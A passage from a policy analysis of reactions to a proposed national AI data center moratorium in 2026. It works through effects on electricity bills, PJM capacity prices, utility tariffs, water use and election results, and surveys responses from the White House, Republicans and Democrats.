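| It adds $0.4bn of cost | $1.4bn | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents | $1,167 |
| Utility spends $0.4bn, data center never comes | $1.4bn | 10 TWh | 14.0 cents | $1,400 |

Below the break-even point of $0.2 billion, the data center costs less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to serve and lowers the average, and above that point it raises the average.

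If the data center would have added only $0.1 billion, a halt would cost the household $83 a year in lost savings. If it would have added $0.4 billion, a halt would save the household $167. So Pingree's claim at the Capitol that data centers raise bills may be true for only some utilities.

In the last case, a halt prevents the $400 increase if it comes before the utility commits its money, but causes the increase if it comes after the utility has spent the money and before the data center opens. The Moratorium Act would stop work on half-built sites from the day it became law, so it would probably leave some utilities with new equipment that nobody uses.

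Some of those commitments are already large. Utility Dive's *Utilities seek PJM, MISO market changes* (2026) reports that Entergy had signed firm pipeline contracts for enough gas to supply 10 new power plants in Louisiana. In West Virginia, FirstEnergy's utilities won approval for a $2.5 billion gas plant over the objections of consumer advocates, who doubted the demand forecasts and feared that ratepayers would bear the risk. Utility Dive has also reported that AI data centers would be hard to replace once a utility has planned around them, and the costs could then fall on ratepayers or cooperative members.

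This seems to me the best argument a utility could make against a national halt, though no utility is known to have made it in reply to McGovern. It has limits, because other customers might eventually use the new lines, or data centers might arrive once the halt ended. If demand for AI computing is going to fall short anyway, an early halt would also keep utilities from wasting even more.

### What a large-load tariff can fix

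If the utility in the example had a large-load tariff that charged the data center for all of the $0.4 billion it adds, the data center would pay 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and everyone else would still pay 10. A halt would no longer save the household anything.

The tariff can also help if the data center never comes, provided the developer has signed a contract. Dominion, Appalachian Power and a Virginia cooperative proposed making data centers pay for at least 60% to 80% of the power they contracted for, even if the centers were never built, according to Columbus Free Press. If such payments recovered 80% of the $0.4 billion in the example, other customers would pay 10.8 cents instead of 14. At 60%, they would pay 11.6 cents. Real tariffs apply the percentage to contracted demand, so they could recover more or less than this.

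Utilities can also ask for collateral, which the consultancy E3 defines in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) as property or assets pledged to reduce the risk of non-payment. Collateral matters because a developer whose only asset is an unfinished building may be unable to pay. Another problem is that a contract can end while customers are still paying off the power line. Cappers (2026), of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, presented tariffs as a way to reduce "some" of the financial risks data centers pose to utilities.

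If the data center adds only $0.1 billion of cost and the tariff charges it exactly that, other customers still pay 10 cents and get none of the savings. The California utility PG&E wants to share the savings. Its target is to cut bills by 1% to 2% for each gigawatt of new demand, according to Energy Central's *PG&E avoids ‘big bets’ as data center demand softens*.

Regulators can fairly easily trace a new substation to the data center next to it, but regional costs are harder to assign because a transmission line that serves several states has many users. AES Indiana's deal to supply Google raised this problem, according to Utility Dive's *BAAJA advances to uncertain fate* (2026). One speaker quoted by S&P Global asked whether anyone had worked out how to charge data centers adequately for transmission, and answered, "I would argue no".

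### The price of having enough power plants

Utility tariffs also do little about wholesale prices. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, at a price set in a capacity auction. It forecasts how much capacity the region will need, then accepts offers from the cheapest up until it has enough. The last offer accepted sets the price for all of them, so a higher forecast raises the price of the whole region's capacity, including the part that serves households.

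PJM currently limits the price to between $175 and $325 per megawatt per day. For a home that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, which is a fairly high assumption, that comes to between about $192 and $356 a year. Data centers in another state could cause the household to pay the difference, even if the utility serving those data centers has an excellent large-load tariff.

PJM's capacity auction relies on forecasts, so it could even pay for capacity to serve data centers that don't exist. Two days after the November call, state ratepayer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor were urging PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that they warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs and a threat to reliability. Their request wasn't a reply to McGovern, but it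 addresses the same complaint about bills without stopping any construction. In early November, Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, had asked federal regulators for a related change, a "prompt" auction held shortly before the power is needed, which would give forecasts less time to go wrong.

### What studies of prices have found

The most useful national study of actual prices is evidence against the moratorium supporters' case. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025), by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. In its statistical model, 10% more demand went with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, which is consistent with utilities spreading fixed costs over more sales. The study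 covers all demand growth, not just data centers, and compares whole states, so it can't show what happened to customers near a particular site.

In the capacity market, by contrast, PJM's market monitor found that existing and forecast data centers accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the auction for the year beginning June 2025. It calculated this in 2025 by recalculating the auction results without them. An analysis quoted by Energy Central attributes conditions in the capacity market "almost entirely" to data centers.

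PJM's total wholesale costs, of which capacity is only a part, had reached $56.7 billion for the year by late August 2026, up 46%, and the monitor put data centers' share at 9%, according to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). That share is about $5 billion, while the total had risen by about $18 billion, so on this measure data centers don't account for most of the increase.

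The national and PJM results can be reconciled because they reflect different supply conditions. The Berkeley Lab data end in 2024, before the expensive capacity auction took effect, and for much of that period many utilities had enough spare capacity to serve new customers cheaply. PJM has since become short of supply. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission blames rising prices on fast-growing demand, retiring power plants and slow construction of new ones. PJM is now roughly closer to the 11.7-cent case, whereas the country as a whole was closer to the 9.2-cent case before 2025.

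Most studies of future electricity bills predict increases. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in January 2026 that data centers were increasing demand faster than utilities could increase supply, according to Construction Owners' *Study Warns Data Centers Could Raise Energy Bills* (2026). The Pennsylvania commission hired the consultancy Synapse to model prices and reliability under several scenarios. Such models are useful for planning, but they depend on the same uncertain forecasts that utilities were cutting in November.

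I would give the PJM capacity result the most weight when judging a halt, because it concerns data centers specifically and the shortage is recent. But a halt would not save customers the whole $9.3 billion in a similar auction, because that estimate includes data centers that were already running, and the Moratorium Act would let those continue.

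## How did the White House answer?

Neither President Trump nor any spokesperson or other official is known to have replied to the November call or threatened to veto the Moratorium Act itself. McGovern had attacked the White House directly, so a reply would not have been surprising, but Trump was probably traveling at the time. He returned on 19 November from a three-day trip to the Philippines and China, according to *Trump Says He Will Penalize Companies* (Andrews and Wegmann, 2026).

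Trump had already threatened to veto almost anything a Democratic Congress might send him. The day before the election he told a podcast host, "I guess I'll become Mr. Veto" (Tom Sanders, *Trump says he'll become ‘Mr. Veto’ if Democrats win midterms*, Newsweek, 2026). He expected Democrats to tire of the vetoes after a month or two and "make a deal". On election night he posted a picture of a red hat with the word VETO on it. A week later a White House spokeswoman, Lauren Bis, said Trump was "willing to work with anyone" but warned Democrats against "radical left policies" (Lotz, *The new battle for Congress*, 2026).

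These positions all predated the call by at least a week, and none was about data centers. Trump still seems very likely to veto the Moratorium Act, because he has supported data center construction even when it hurt his party. Democrats alone don't have the votes to override him.

### What Trump said after the election

Trump's first relevant comment after the defeat was about the stock market. The Nasdaq fell about 5.5% on 5 November amid fears that the new Congress would slow or restrict AI, according to *Bitter Loser Trump Takes Petty Swipe at Voters After Crushing Defeat* (Palmer, 2026). Trump blamed the Democrats' victory and told Americans, "you only have yourselves to blame!" Investors evidently took the risk of restrictions seriously, although one day's trading can have many causes. The fall came 12 days before the House Democrats' press conference.

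Trump also wrote in a post that if Congress failed to pass BAAJA, the permitting bill, "China will take any Data Center that we don't want." The quotation comes from a critic of the bill, Symons (2026), in *The BAAJA Data Center Trap*, published on 23 November. Trump wrote the post between the election and that date, so it may predate the November call. He was arguing for faster permits, not replying to McGovern.

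Trump supplied the other much-quoted line at a White House press conference on 20 November, three days after the call. He was celebrating the Senate's approval of BAAJA the night before, which he said would cause "tremendous amounts of new building", and added, "We are going to fight very hard for the data centers." Symons read this as a promise to build a great many of them. Andrews and Wegmann reported it as a promise to make companies build in the United States rather than abroad. Trump may well have meant both.

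Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centers in other countries "because China will take all of them", then said that they could, but would pay "a tremendous tax". He hadn't yet discussed the idea with his staff, according to *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026). The idea has problems because only Congress can impose a federal tax, and companies often need data centers abroad for reliability, for faster service or because local law requires it, as Bragg (2026) pointed out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*. Her report mentions neither the House Democrats nor a moratorium, so these remarks are best treated as a later general statement about data centers.

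Both Trump and the Moratorium Act's sponsors worry that construction will move abroad. Trump's proposed tax would apply to companies that move, while the Act's export ban would withhold the chips.

Trump signed BAAJA, an energy permitting overhaul, into law on 3 December, which worried residents of Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers are already contentious (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law*). The signing was the administration's most important action on data centers in the weeks after the call for a moratorium, but it was not a response to the call, since the bill had been in preparation for months.

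### Did the tone change after the defeat?

On 31 August Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and that those that wanted low taxes and plenty of jobs should "let Data Reign". He called the industry a golden goose and said China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centers. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’* reproduces most of the post.

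Trump had been only a little gentler earlier in the summer. In July he told technology companies to persuade communities and said, "You can't fight it. You have to go with it" (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump urges communities to ignore data center complaints*). In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a data center. James Henson, a political researcher at the University of Texas, said this made the White House look "tone deaf at best" (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026, *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic*).

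By 20 November Trump was advising towns on bargaining: "Make the deal. They have plenty of money. Take it." This was friendlier than calling them backwards, but he gave the same reasons as in August: lower taxes, more money and competition with China. His post about the stock market had also repeated a phrase from the August post almost word for word. The defeat may have softened his tone, at least for one press conference, but it didn't change his position.

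His advice to make a deal is sensible, but a town can get a good price only if the company believes the town might refuse, and Trump had ridiculed refusing in August. Voters had favored limits in 52 of the year's 53 ballot measures on data centers, according to figures Bragg cited from the election website Ballotpedia. Those votes probably did more for towns' bargaining power than anything the White House had done. A national moratorium would take the choice away from towns while it lasted. Afterwards, the Moratorium Act would require a law letting affected communities reject projects, which would give them strong bargaining power.

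### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The administration's main alternative to a halt is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Trump launched with seven technology companies on 4 March 2026. In the official record published by GovInfo (2026), he said the companies would "fully cover the cost of increased electricity production required for AI data centers". He said the same day that data centers "need some PR help" because people wrongly thought they raised electricity prices. In a transcript published by Senate Democrats (2026), he conceded that prices had risen in some areas but promised that it "won't happen anymore".

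Republican governors and utilities joined in July (Davidson and Brugger, 2026, *Republicans struggle for footing on data center response ahead of midterms*). Trump planned to announce on 23 July that 23 governors had signed, according to *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026). Their signatures could matter because governors in many states appoint the officials who set electricity rates.

The pledge is voluntary, and nobody has a clear way to enforce it. Trump can't set household electricity rates, and a customer whose bill rose would probably have no claim against a company for breaking a promise to the president. The pledge becomes binding only if state regulators write it into a large-load tariff or a utility puts it in a contract. Governors who signed could push for that, but their signatures don't oblige regulators to act.

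Another weakness is that Trump wants companies to build their own power plants, which "doesn't happen overnight", as Bedayn and colleagues put it. Until the plants are running, the data centers have to take power from the grid or wait. In August, Trump told his former lawyer Michael Cohen that data centers were not taking power from the grid, according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). That's wrong as a general claim, since PJM's market monitor attributed 9% of the region's wholesale power costs to data centers that same month.

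Trump also promises that bills will fall, but a data center that covers only its own costs won't lower other customers' bills. If it builds a plant that supplies only itself and never connects to the grid, the utility has neither new costs nor new income, so other customers' rates would stay roughly where they were. (They might rise a little if the plant burned enough gas to push up the price of gas.) For bills to fall, the data center would have to sell cheap surplus power, or connect to the grid and pay the utility more than it costs to serve, which some may do.

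The president has also sometimes exaggerated the industry's needs. In his 23 July speech on the pledge, which Senate Democrats (2026) also transcribed, he said that AI needs more than twice the electricity the country now produces. Pallone's office, which has good reason to stress the demand, cites a forecast of just over 15% of national consumption by 2030. If Trump's figure were right, it would be a strong argument for the moratorium.

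"Pay their own way" is also hard to reconcile with an order Trump signed a year earlier. In it, he directed the secretary of commerce to support large data center projects with loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). To qualify, a data center must add more than 100 megawatts of demand, five times the Moratorium Act's threshold. A company could therefore keep its promise on electricity while taxpayers helped pay for the rest of the site.

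Congress has gone some way toward turning the pledge into law. Rep. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told Davidson and Brugger that the pledge was the "model" for the Ratepayer Protection Act. The House passed that bill on 16 September (Merino 2026, *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*). Trump endorsed it at a rally in Vandalia, Ohio, on 3 October, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026, *Trump*). But the bill would only require states to consider a standard that makes data centers pay for grid upgrades, and a state could still reject it. The Moratorium Act goes much further by asking for a law that ensures new data centers don't raise energy bills.

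### Would China take the data centers?

"You can't just turn them off," Trump said of data centers at the Ohio rally. "They'll go to China." A literal move to China is unlikely. An American company that can't build in Ohio would look first at Indiana or Texas, or at friendly countries if the halt were national. U.S. law bars the sale of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China, so the company couldn't legally equip a similar site there. Some Nvidia processors have reached China anyway, as Rainey noted, but smuggling depends on how well the government enforces export controls and has little to do with whether a town approves a building permit.

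The more serious version of the argument is that China would keep building while the United States paused. China has plenty of land and has been adding power plants quickly, but it lacks chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Around the same time, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. Its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. Both figures are more than a year old, and Chinese output has probably grown since.

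They still allow a rough calculation. With a 75 to 15 American lead and American capacity frozen, China would catch up in about two years and four months if its capacity doubled every year, or in more than four and a half years if it doubled every two. These doubling times are invented, and the real American lead may be larger or smaller. A one-year pause would leave the United States well ahead, but a halt of several years might not. The Moratorium Act has no end date and would also forbid upgrades to existing sites, so the argument about China is much stronger against this bill than against a short pause like New York's.

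Trump's own boasts weaken his case. He said on 20 November that the country was "10 years ahead of China in chipmaking", and had told Cohen that it led in AI "by a lot". He gave no evidence for the ten years, but if he is right, the country can wait a while and still be ahead. His supporters could fairly answer that the lead exists because companies kept building, but that doesn't explain why a one-year delay would end it.

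In reply, the Moratorium Act's sponsors can point to the bill's export ban, which would block American chips from going to countries without similar laws. With the ban in place, China could not simply buy the hardware that American companies were no longer installing. The ban would help most with chips that are now legal to export, including those bound for third countries. It might also help Huawei, by leaving it the foreign customers who could no longer buy American chips.

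The bill's findings also question whether the race is worth winning, since some of the people quoted there fear that advanced AI might cause mass unemployment or human extinction. On that view, it would be better to persuade China to slow down too. Whether China would agree depends on diplomacy, which chip counts don't measure. The counts also can't show how far a lead in computing becomes a lead in AI, because Chinese companies might get more out of each chip or learn from American models. It's also hard to count chips that smugglers have hidden.

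The argument also has an economic version that doesn't depend on China. Fortune (2026) agreed with Trump that data center spending had become one of the largest supports for American growth that year. A national halt would suddenly remove much of that support. The economy would lose less than the full amount of the spending, since money spent on imported servers doesn't add to U.S. output, but it would lose construction wages and local contracts.

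### Do data centers use water?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has claimed that data centers "don't use water". The remark has no known link to the November call, but it contradicts one of the main complaints at the Capitol, and it is false as a general claim. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that U.S. data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, mostly for cooling.

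Lutnick's claim is close to true of some newer buildings. In an evaporative system, water absorbs heat from the equipment and part of it evaporates in a cooling tower, so the operator has to keep adding more. In a closed loop, the same water recirculates, and if fans cool it with outside air, the site needs very little more after the first filling. But fans and chillers usually use more electricity, and many power plants evaporate water too. Berkeley Lab estimated that generating data centers' electricity consumed about 211 billion gallons of water, about 12 times what the data centers used on site.

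Some of the moratorium's supporters exaggerate in the other direction. An American household uses roughly 300 gallons of water a day, so the on-site figure equals the use of about 155,000 homes. Including the water used by power plants raises that to about 2.1 million. Food & Water Watch puts it at 18.5 million households, nearly nine times as many, without citing a source. The industry has grown since 2023, but such a large increase would need evidence.

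National water totals are a poor guide to the effect on one town. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when supplies are often lowest, and a site could be a serious burden in a desert even if it would hardly matter beside a large river. Berkeley Lab also had to model much of its estimate, because many operators don't publish meter readings.

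## How did Republicans answer?

The closest thing to a Republican reply came from Rep. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received the Moratorium Act. Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* on 18 November, the day after the press conference, that Guthrie "remains firmly opposed" to a pause on data centers.

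It is unclear whether Guthrie was answering the House Democrats or restating his existing position. The timing suggests a reply, but reporters had been asking about moratoriums since the election, and "remains" fits a view he had held since at least May. There is no known reply from House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Republican leaders or any other Republican in Congress. Republicans could ignore the call for a while because they controlled both chambers until January and the bill could not move without them.

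Guthrie had given his reasons earlier in the year. On 12 May he criticized proposals to pause or limit data centers over power concerns, as Mackie (2026) reported in *Guthrie Pushes Summer Timeline for Bipartisan Permitting Reform*. He wanted Congress to speed up permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines instead. He added in a June press release, *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026), that winning the AI race was "essential to securing America's future global leadership".

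More power plants would ease the shortage in PJM's region, but they take years to build and someone has to pay for them. Guthrie's reasons also don't address the Moratorium Act's requirements on AI safety and jobs.

He also suspected that foreign adversaries were promoting the opposition to data centers. In June he and two Republican subcommittee chairs asked administration officials, including the FBI director, to investigate whether China, Russia and others were doing so, according to Roll Call's *GOP consensus elusive on timing, scope of data centers bill* (2026). Seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community in a May Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Propaganda probably doesn't explain most of that opposition, though foreign accounts may well have spread some of the complaints. The complaints about bills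 and water could also be true even if foreign accounts spread them.

### What the Ratepayer Protection Act would do

Guthrie's alternative to a halt is the Ratepayer Protection Act. He had once been unsure that a federal law was necessary, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. By late April his committee was considering bills to shield households from higher rates. *Republicans pivot to action on data center power costs* (Portuondo, 2026) described them as the first concrete proposals the party's leadership had rallied around. By June, *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) reported that his own Kentucky district was one of the country's data center battlegrounds.

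Reps. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) on 18 June. It would amend a 1978 law that Congress uses to propose standards to state electricity regulators without imposing them, as it did for electric vehicle charging in 2021. The regulators must hold a public hearing on the proposed standard and decide whether to adopt it. If they decline, they must publish their reasons.

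Under the proposed standard, a very large customer would pay the "full, incremental cost" of any power plant, transmission line or local equipment needed to serve it, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). Incremental cost means the cost the utility would not otherwise have had. The customer would also have to provide financial assurances, such as collateral, to cover the upgrades.

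This is essentially a large-load tariff, so in a state that adopted the standard, a moratorium would save other customers little or nothing on those upgrades.

The bill's weakness is that states would only have to consider the standard. Guthrie said that the bill "will ensure that data centers pay their own way", but a state that wanted to attract developers with cheap power could hold its hearing and decline the standard. Rep. Bob Latta of Ohio, who chairs the energy subcommittee, pointed out that many states, including his own, already have such tariffs. The bill would therefore matter most in states that are willing to adopt a tariff but haven't yet done so. It could still be worthwhile, since a compulsory hearing would at least make regulators explain their decisions in public.

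The standard would apply only to customers that need 100 megawatts or more at one site or campus, five times the Moratorium Act's main threshold. A 90-megawatt data center would be exempt, though it could draw as much power as about 72,000 homes. The standard would also do little about regional capacity prices, which households pay even when a nearby data center pays for every upgrade it causes.

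Guthrie's committee also considered a stricter rule for water. A draft bill it discussed in September would prohibit states from letting public water systems recover data centers' costs from any other customer, according to Roll Call. States would have to follow that rule, not just consider it. So House Republicans were willing at least to discuss binding federal limits on who pays, even though their main bill had none.

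### How the bill got stuck

The committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act 52–0 on 21 July. Democrats voted for it somewhat reluctantly. Pallone said the committee's bills were "a good start" but didn't go far enough (E&E News, *House committee narrows data center energy bill*). His June call for a national moratorium had overshadowed an earlier vote on the bill and put him at odds with Guthrie (E&E News, *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*).

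After the unanimous vote, the main resistance came from Republicans. A leadership aide told Roll Call in early September that leaders had "heard concerns from members". Critics said the bill would make the United States less competitive with China and that companies' voluntary promises made it unnecessary. They objected that a committee change had singled out data centers while sparing other big industrial users of power. They also called the bill a one-size-fits-all federal standard, although each state could reject it. Guthrie admitted that the "data center world" also still had objections.

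Republicans in competitive districts were impatient. Johnson discussed data centers with first-term members on 31 August, the day Trump wrote that communities without them would end up backwards and poor. Rep. Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania said afterwards that "our communities are begging us for help", according to Davidson and Brugger. Guthrie wanted members to be able to tell voters before the election that the House had addressed their concern.

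The House passed the bill 417–3 on 16 September, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Leaders used a fast procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, so they must have been confident of Democratic votes.

On 30 September, the Senate voted 57–43 in favor of ending debate on taking up the bill, three short of the 60 votes needed. Republicans held fewer than 57 seats, so some Democrats must have voted with them, but most Democrats blocked it. Edwards reported that the Democrats' leader, Chuck Schumer, had called the bill "toothless". Two days before the vote, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had used almost the same words about a pending measure on AI's electricity costs, probably this one.

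"Toothless" fairly describes what the bill would compel states to do, but it's a little too harsh as a prediction, because some states would probably adopt the standard once they had to consider it. Oddly, nearly all House Democrats voted for the bill, and most Senate Democrats then stopped it. House members facing reelection had little reason to vote against lower electricity bills, however weak the measure, while Senate Democrats could hope for a stronger one after the election. Senate Democrats may also have been reluctant to hand a success to Jon Husted of Ohio, who sponsored the Senate version and would lose his seat to the Democrat Sherrod Brown five weeks later.

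Republicans therefore had no law to cite when McGovern and his colleagues spoke at the Capitol, but they could fairly say that Democrats had blocked one.

### The conservative case against a ban

For months before the House Democrats' call, some conservatives outside Congress had been arguing that Republicans should defend data centers openly. Turner (2026), in *Why Conservatives Shouldn’t Fall For The Left’s Data Center Scare Tactic*, warned candidates not to borrow from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. Turner called data centers "private construction projects with private financing" and contrasted them with California's high-speed rail line. Pinsker (2026), in *Republicans Are Pandering to Data Center Hysteria*, argued that Republicans who joined the opposition were helping China win the AI race.

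Turner's argument is strongest against a ban on projects that pay for themselves. A company that buys land, generates its own power and obeys the pollution laws is using its own property, and on conservative principles the government needs a good reason to stop it. Many data centers don't fit that description, because states waive their taxes and utilities may spread their costs across other customers. A conservative could propose ending the tax breaks and charging data centers the full cost of their power, while leaving companies free to build.

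Rep. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who often defies his party's leaders, applied a similar principle against the industry. In March, House Republicans were preparing a bill to keep data center permits in force during court challenges to their environmental reviews. Massie said he would vote no "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law", according to E&amp;E News' *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers*. The sponsors withdrew the bill, though they gave procedural reasons. "If the regulations are too onerous, repeal them for everyone," Massie said in Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*. He would presumably dislike the Moratorium Act on the same principle, because it singles out one industry for a ban, but he has no known reply to the November call.

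Local control is another conservative value that could be used against both sides. Responding to Trump's remark about backward towns, Bresnahan said his communities "know what they want to live next to". If towns should decide, Washington shouldn't push data centers on them or forbid a town that wants one. This argument is weaker when a data center harms people outside the town, as it can by raising their electricity rates or polluting their air.

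### Republicans who want limits

Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute close to the Trump administration, told a post-election gathering on 11 November that Republicans had made an "underappreciated mistake" on data centers. The left, he said, "did a brilliant job, politically speaking, of taking that issue from the right". He spoke six days before the call, so he was not replying to it. Symons quotes his remarks in a warning to Democrats that Republicans planned to use the anger over data centers against them in 2028.

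Roberts complained about how technology companies treat the public, but in the quoted remarks he didn't ask for a moratorium. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, goes further in his campaigning. Symons, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that Bannon now spends 75% of his time fighting data centers and AI. His opposition is also a standing position, and it is unclear whether he backs the Moratorium Act itself.

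Hawley is the clearest Republican supporter in Congress of a national moratorium, and had included one in his plans shortly before the House Democrats called for theirs. As of late August, though, he had not cosponsored Sanders's bill.

Republican support for pauses is more common in the states. By February, Republicans had led or backed bills to temporarily ban data center construction in at least six states (Oklahoma, Georgia, Maryland, New York, Vermont and Virginia), according to Spotlight PA (2026). Kendal Sacchieri, the Oklahoma lawmaker behind one of the bills, said she couldn't understand why Republicans who objected to subsidized wind and solar farms accepted data centers, since both fill up the state's land at taxpayers' expense.

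In August the Republicans' Senate campaign arm warned that the party could lose the Ohio seat because of public hostility to data centers. A summary of Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) describes the responses. Mike Rogers, the Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a one-year statewide moratorium. Rep. Tom Barrett, also of Michigan, attacked "big tech billionaires" and introduced a bill to preserve local control. Gov. Greg Abbott of Texas publicized his order pausing projects awaiting connection to the state's grid.

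After the election, Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Republicans surely won more than two of those races, so the 32 must include some Republicans. But a Republican can support stricter rules, or even a one-year pause in one state, and still oppose the open-ended national halt McGovern asked for, so none of this should count as support for it.

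### The GRID Act

Apart from Hawley's moratorium, the toughest federal proposal with Republican support is the GRID Act, which Hawley introduced with Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Edwards reported that it would bar new data centers that demand 20 megawatts or more from connecting to the electric grid. Developers could still build them but would have to supply their own power.

Edwards also lists a GRID *Savings* Act, which Democrats support. Despite its similar name, it would do different things.

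| Bill | New data centers covered | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | 100 megawatts or more | Make states consider charging them for the upgrades they need |
| GRID Savings Act | 150 megawatts or more | Require them to cover the associated grid costs |
| GRID Act | 20 megawatts or more | Keep them off the grid |
| Moratorium Act | Over 20 megawatts with AI equipment, or any size running AI at scale | Ban construction until Congress passes other laws |

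The GRID Act would protect other customers better than a tariff can. A data center that never connects to the grid needs no new transmission line and doesn't raise the forecast for PJM's capacity auction, so it can't raise the region's capacity price. But other customers would lose any savings from sharing the grid's costs with the data center.

Building without the grid would also cost more, because data centers would need spare generators. A 100-megawatt data center could run on four 25-megawatt generators, but it would need six to keep running with one broken and another under repair. Most generators would probably burn gas, at least at first, so neighbors could get more of the air pollution that Pingree complained about. If companies couldn't get enough generators quickly, the GRID Act would in effect be a partial pause on construction, but without conditions about AI safety or jobs.

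### Did data centers cost Republicans their seats?

Roberts's view that the party made a mistake rests partly on the election results. For evidence, people most often cite a 4 November Newsweek analysis, which concluded that lawmakers with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated, it rated 13 as "AI boosters".

Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) in several categories, using votes, bill sponsorships and public statements, as summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

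The claim requires knowing how many of the boosters lost, but Newsweek reports how many of the losers were boosters. Suppose there were 220 House Republicans. If 70% of them were boosters, then 13 of 154 boosters lost (8.4%), compared with 2 of the 66 others (3%), which would be a striking difference. If 87% were boosters, then 13 of 191 boosters lost, compared with 2 of the 29 others, and both rates are about 7%. (Both the 70% and the 87% are invented.) An average of 3.64 means that the party as a whole leaned toward data centers, so the high share of boosters among the losers was partly to be expected.

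The label "booster" is also broad. The 13 boosters include Evans, who led the Ratepayer Protection Act, and Bresnahan, who had pleaded for Congress to act. The label may not refer to the data center score, since Newsweek wrote about accelerating "AI adoption". A Republican could earn a high score for wanting to compete with China, and Democrats averaged 3.9 on national security too.

The Senate figures are worse. Newsweek says that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two of five is 40%. One of the two it names, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open seat. The count dates from the day after the election, when the list of losers may have been incomplete.

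Even a correct count would not show why the members lost. Members lose in competitive districts, where a national swing is enough to defeat them whatever their views on data centers. Voters also had many other reasons to turn against Republicans, and Newsweek itself names Trump's approval, the cost of living and corruption. ABC News carried an Associated Press report that data center regulation "wasn't among the top issues for most voters".

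The issue could still have mattered by giving people a concrete reason to be angry about prices. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to figures from the ad tracker AdImpact in the same report. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat called Sen. Darlene Graham "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as caring more about Trump's data centers than about her constituents' living costs. Campaigns wouldn't have spent so much if they had thought the issue was useless, although they can misjudge what works.

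Republicans who took a harder line on data centers didn't reliably win either. Abbott had paused projects in Texas, and Democrats won the governorship there anyway. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor attacked the Democrat, David Crowley, for being too soft on data centers. Crowley came out for a moratorium and won. Two races are too few to show whether the harder line helped, and both Republicans might have done worse without it. A better test would compare Republicans in similar districts and check whether those who supported data centers lost more ground since 2024 than the others did.

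## How did other Democrats answer?

It is unclear whether any Democrat outside the group at the Capitol answered the November call directly. Several senior Democrats had already taken positions over the summer, and most of them wanted strict rules for data centers rather than a halt. Democrats' earlier statements can also be compared with their votes on BAAJA, a bill that affected data centers. The Senate passed it two days after the press conference, and the House passed it on 1 December.

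### Frank Pallone's change of order

Pallone's views matter more than most because he is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee. When he backed a halt on 24 June, he became its most powerful supporter among congressional Democrats with authority over energy and the environment, according to *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026). The Office of Rep. Frank Pallone quoted him as "in favor of a national AI data center moratorium" until Congress ensured that data centers wouldn't harm air and water or raise power bills.

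Those conditions are much narrower than the Moratorium Act's. They don't include federal approval of AI products, protection against job losses or a share of the companies' wealth. Pallone spoke on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill, but he was not among its 15 sponsors two months later.

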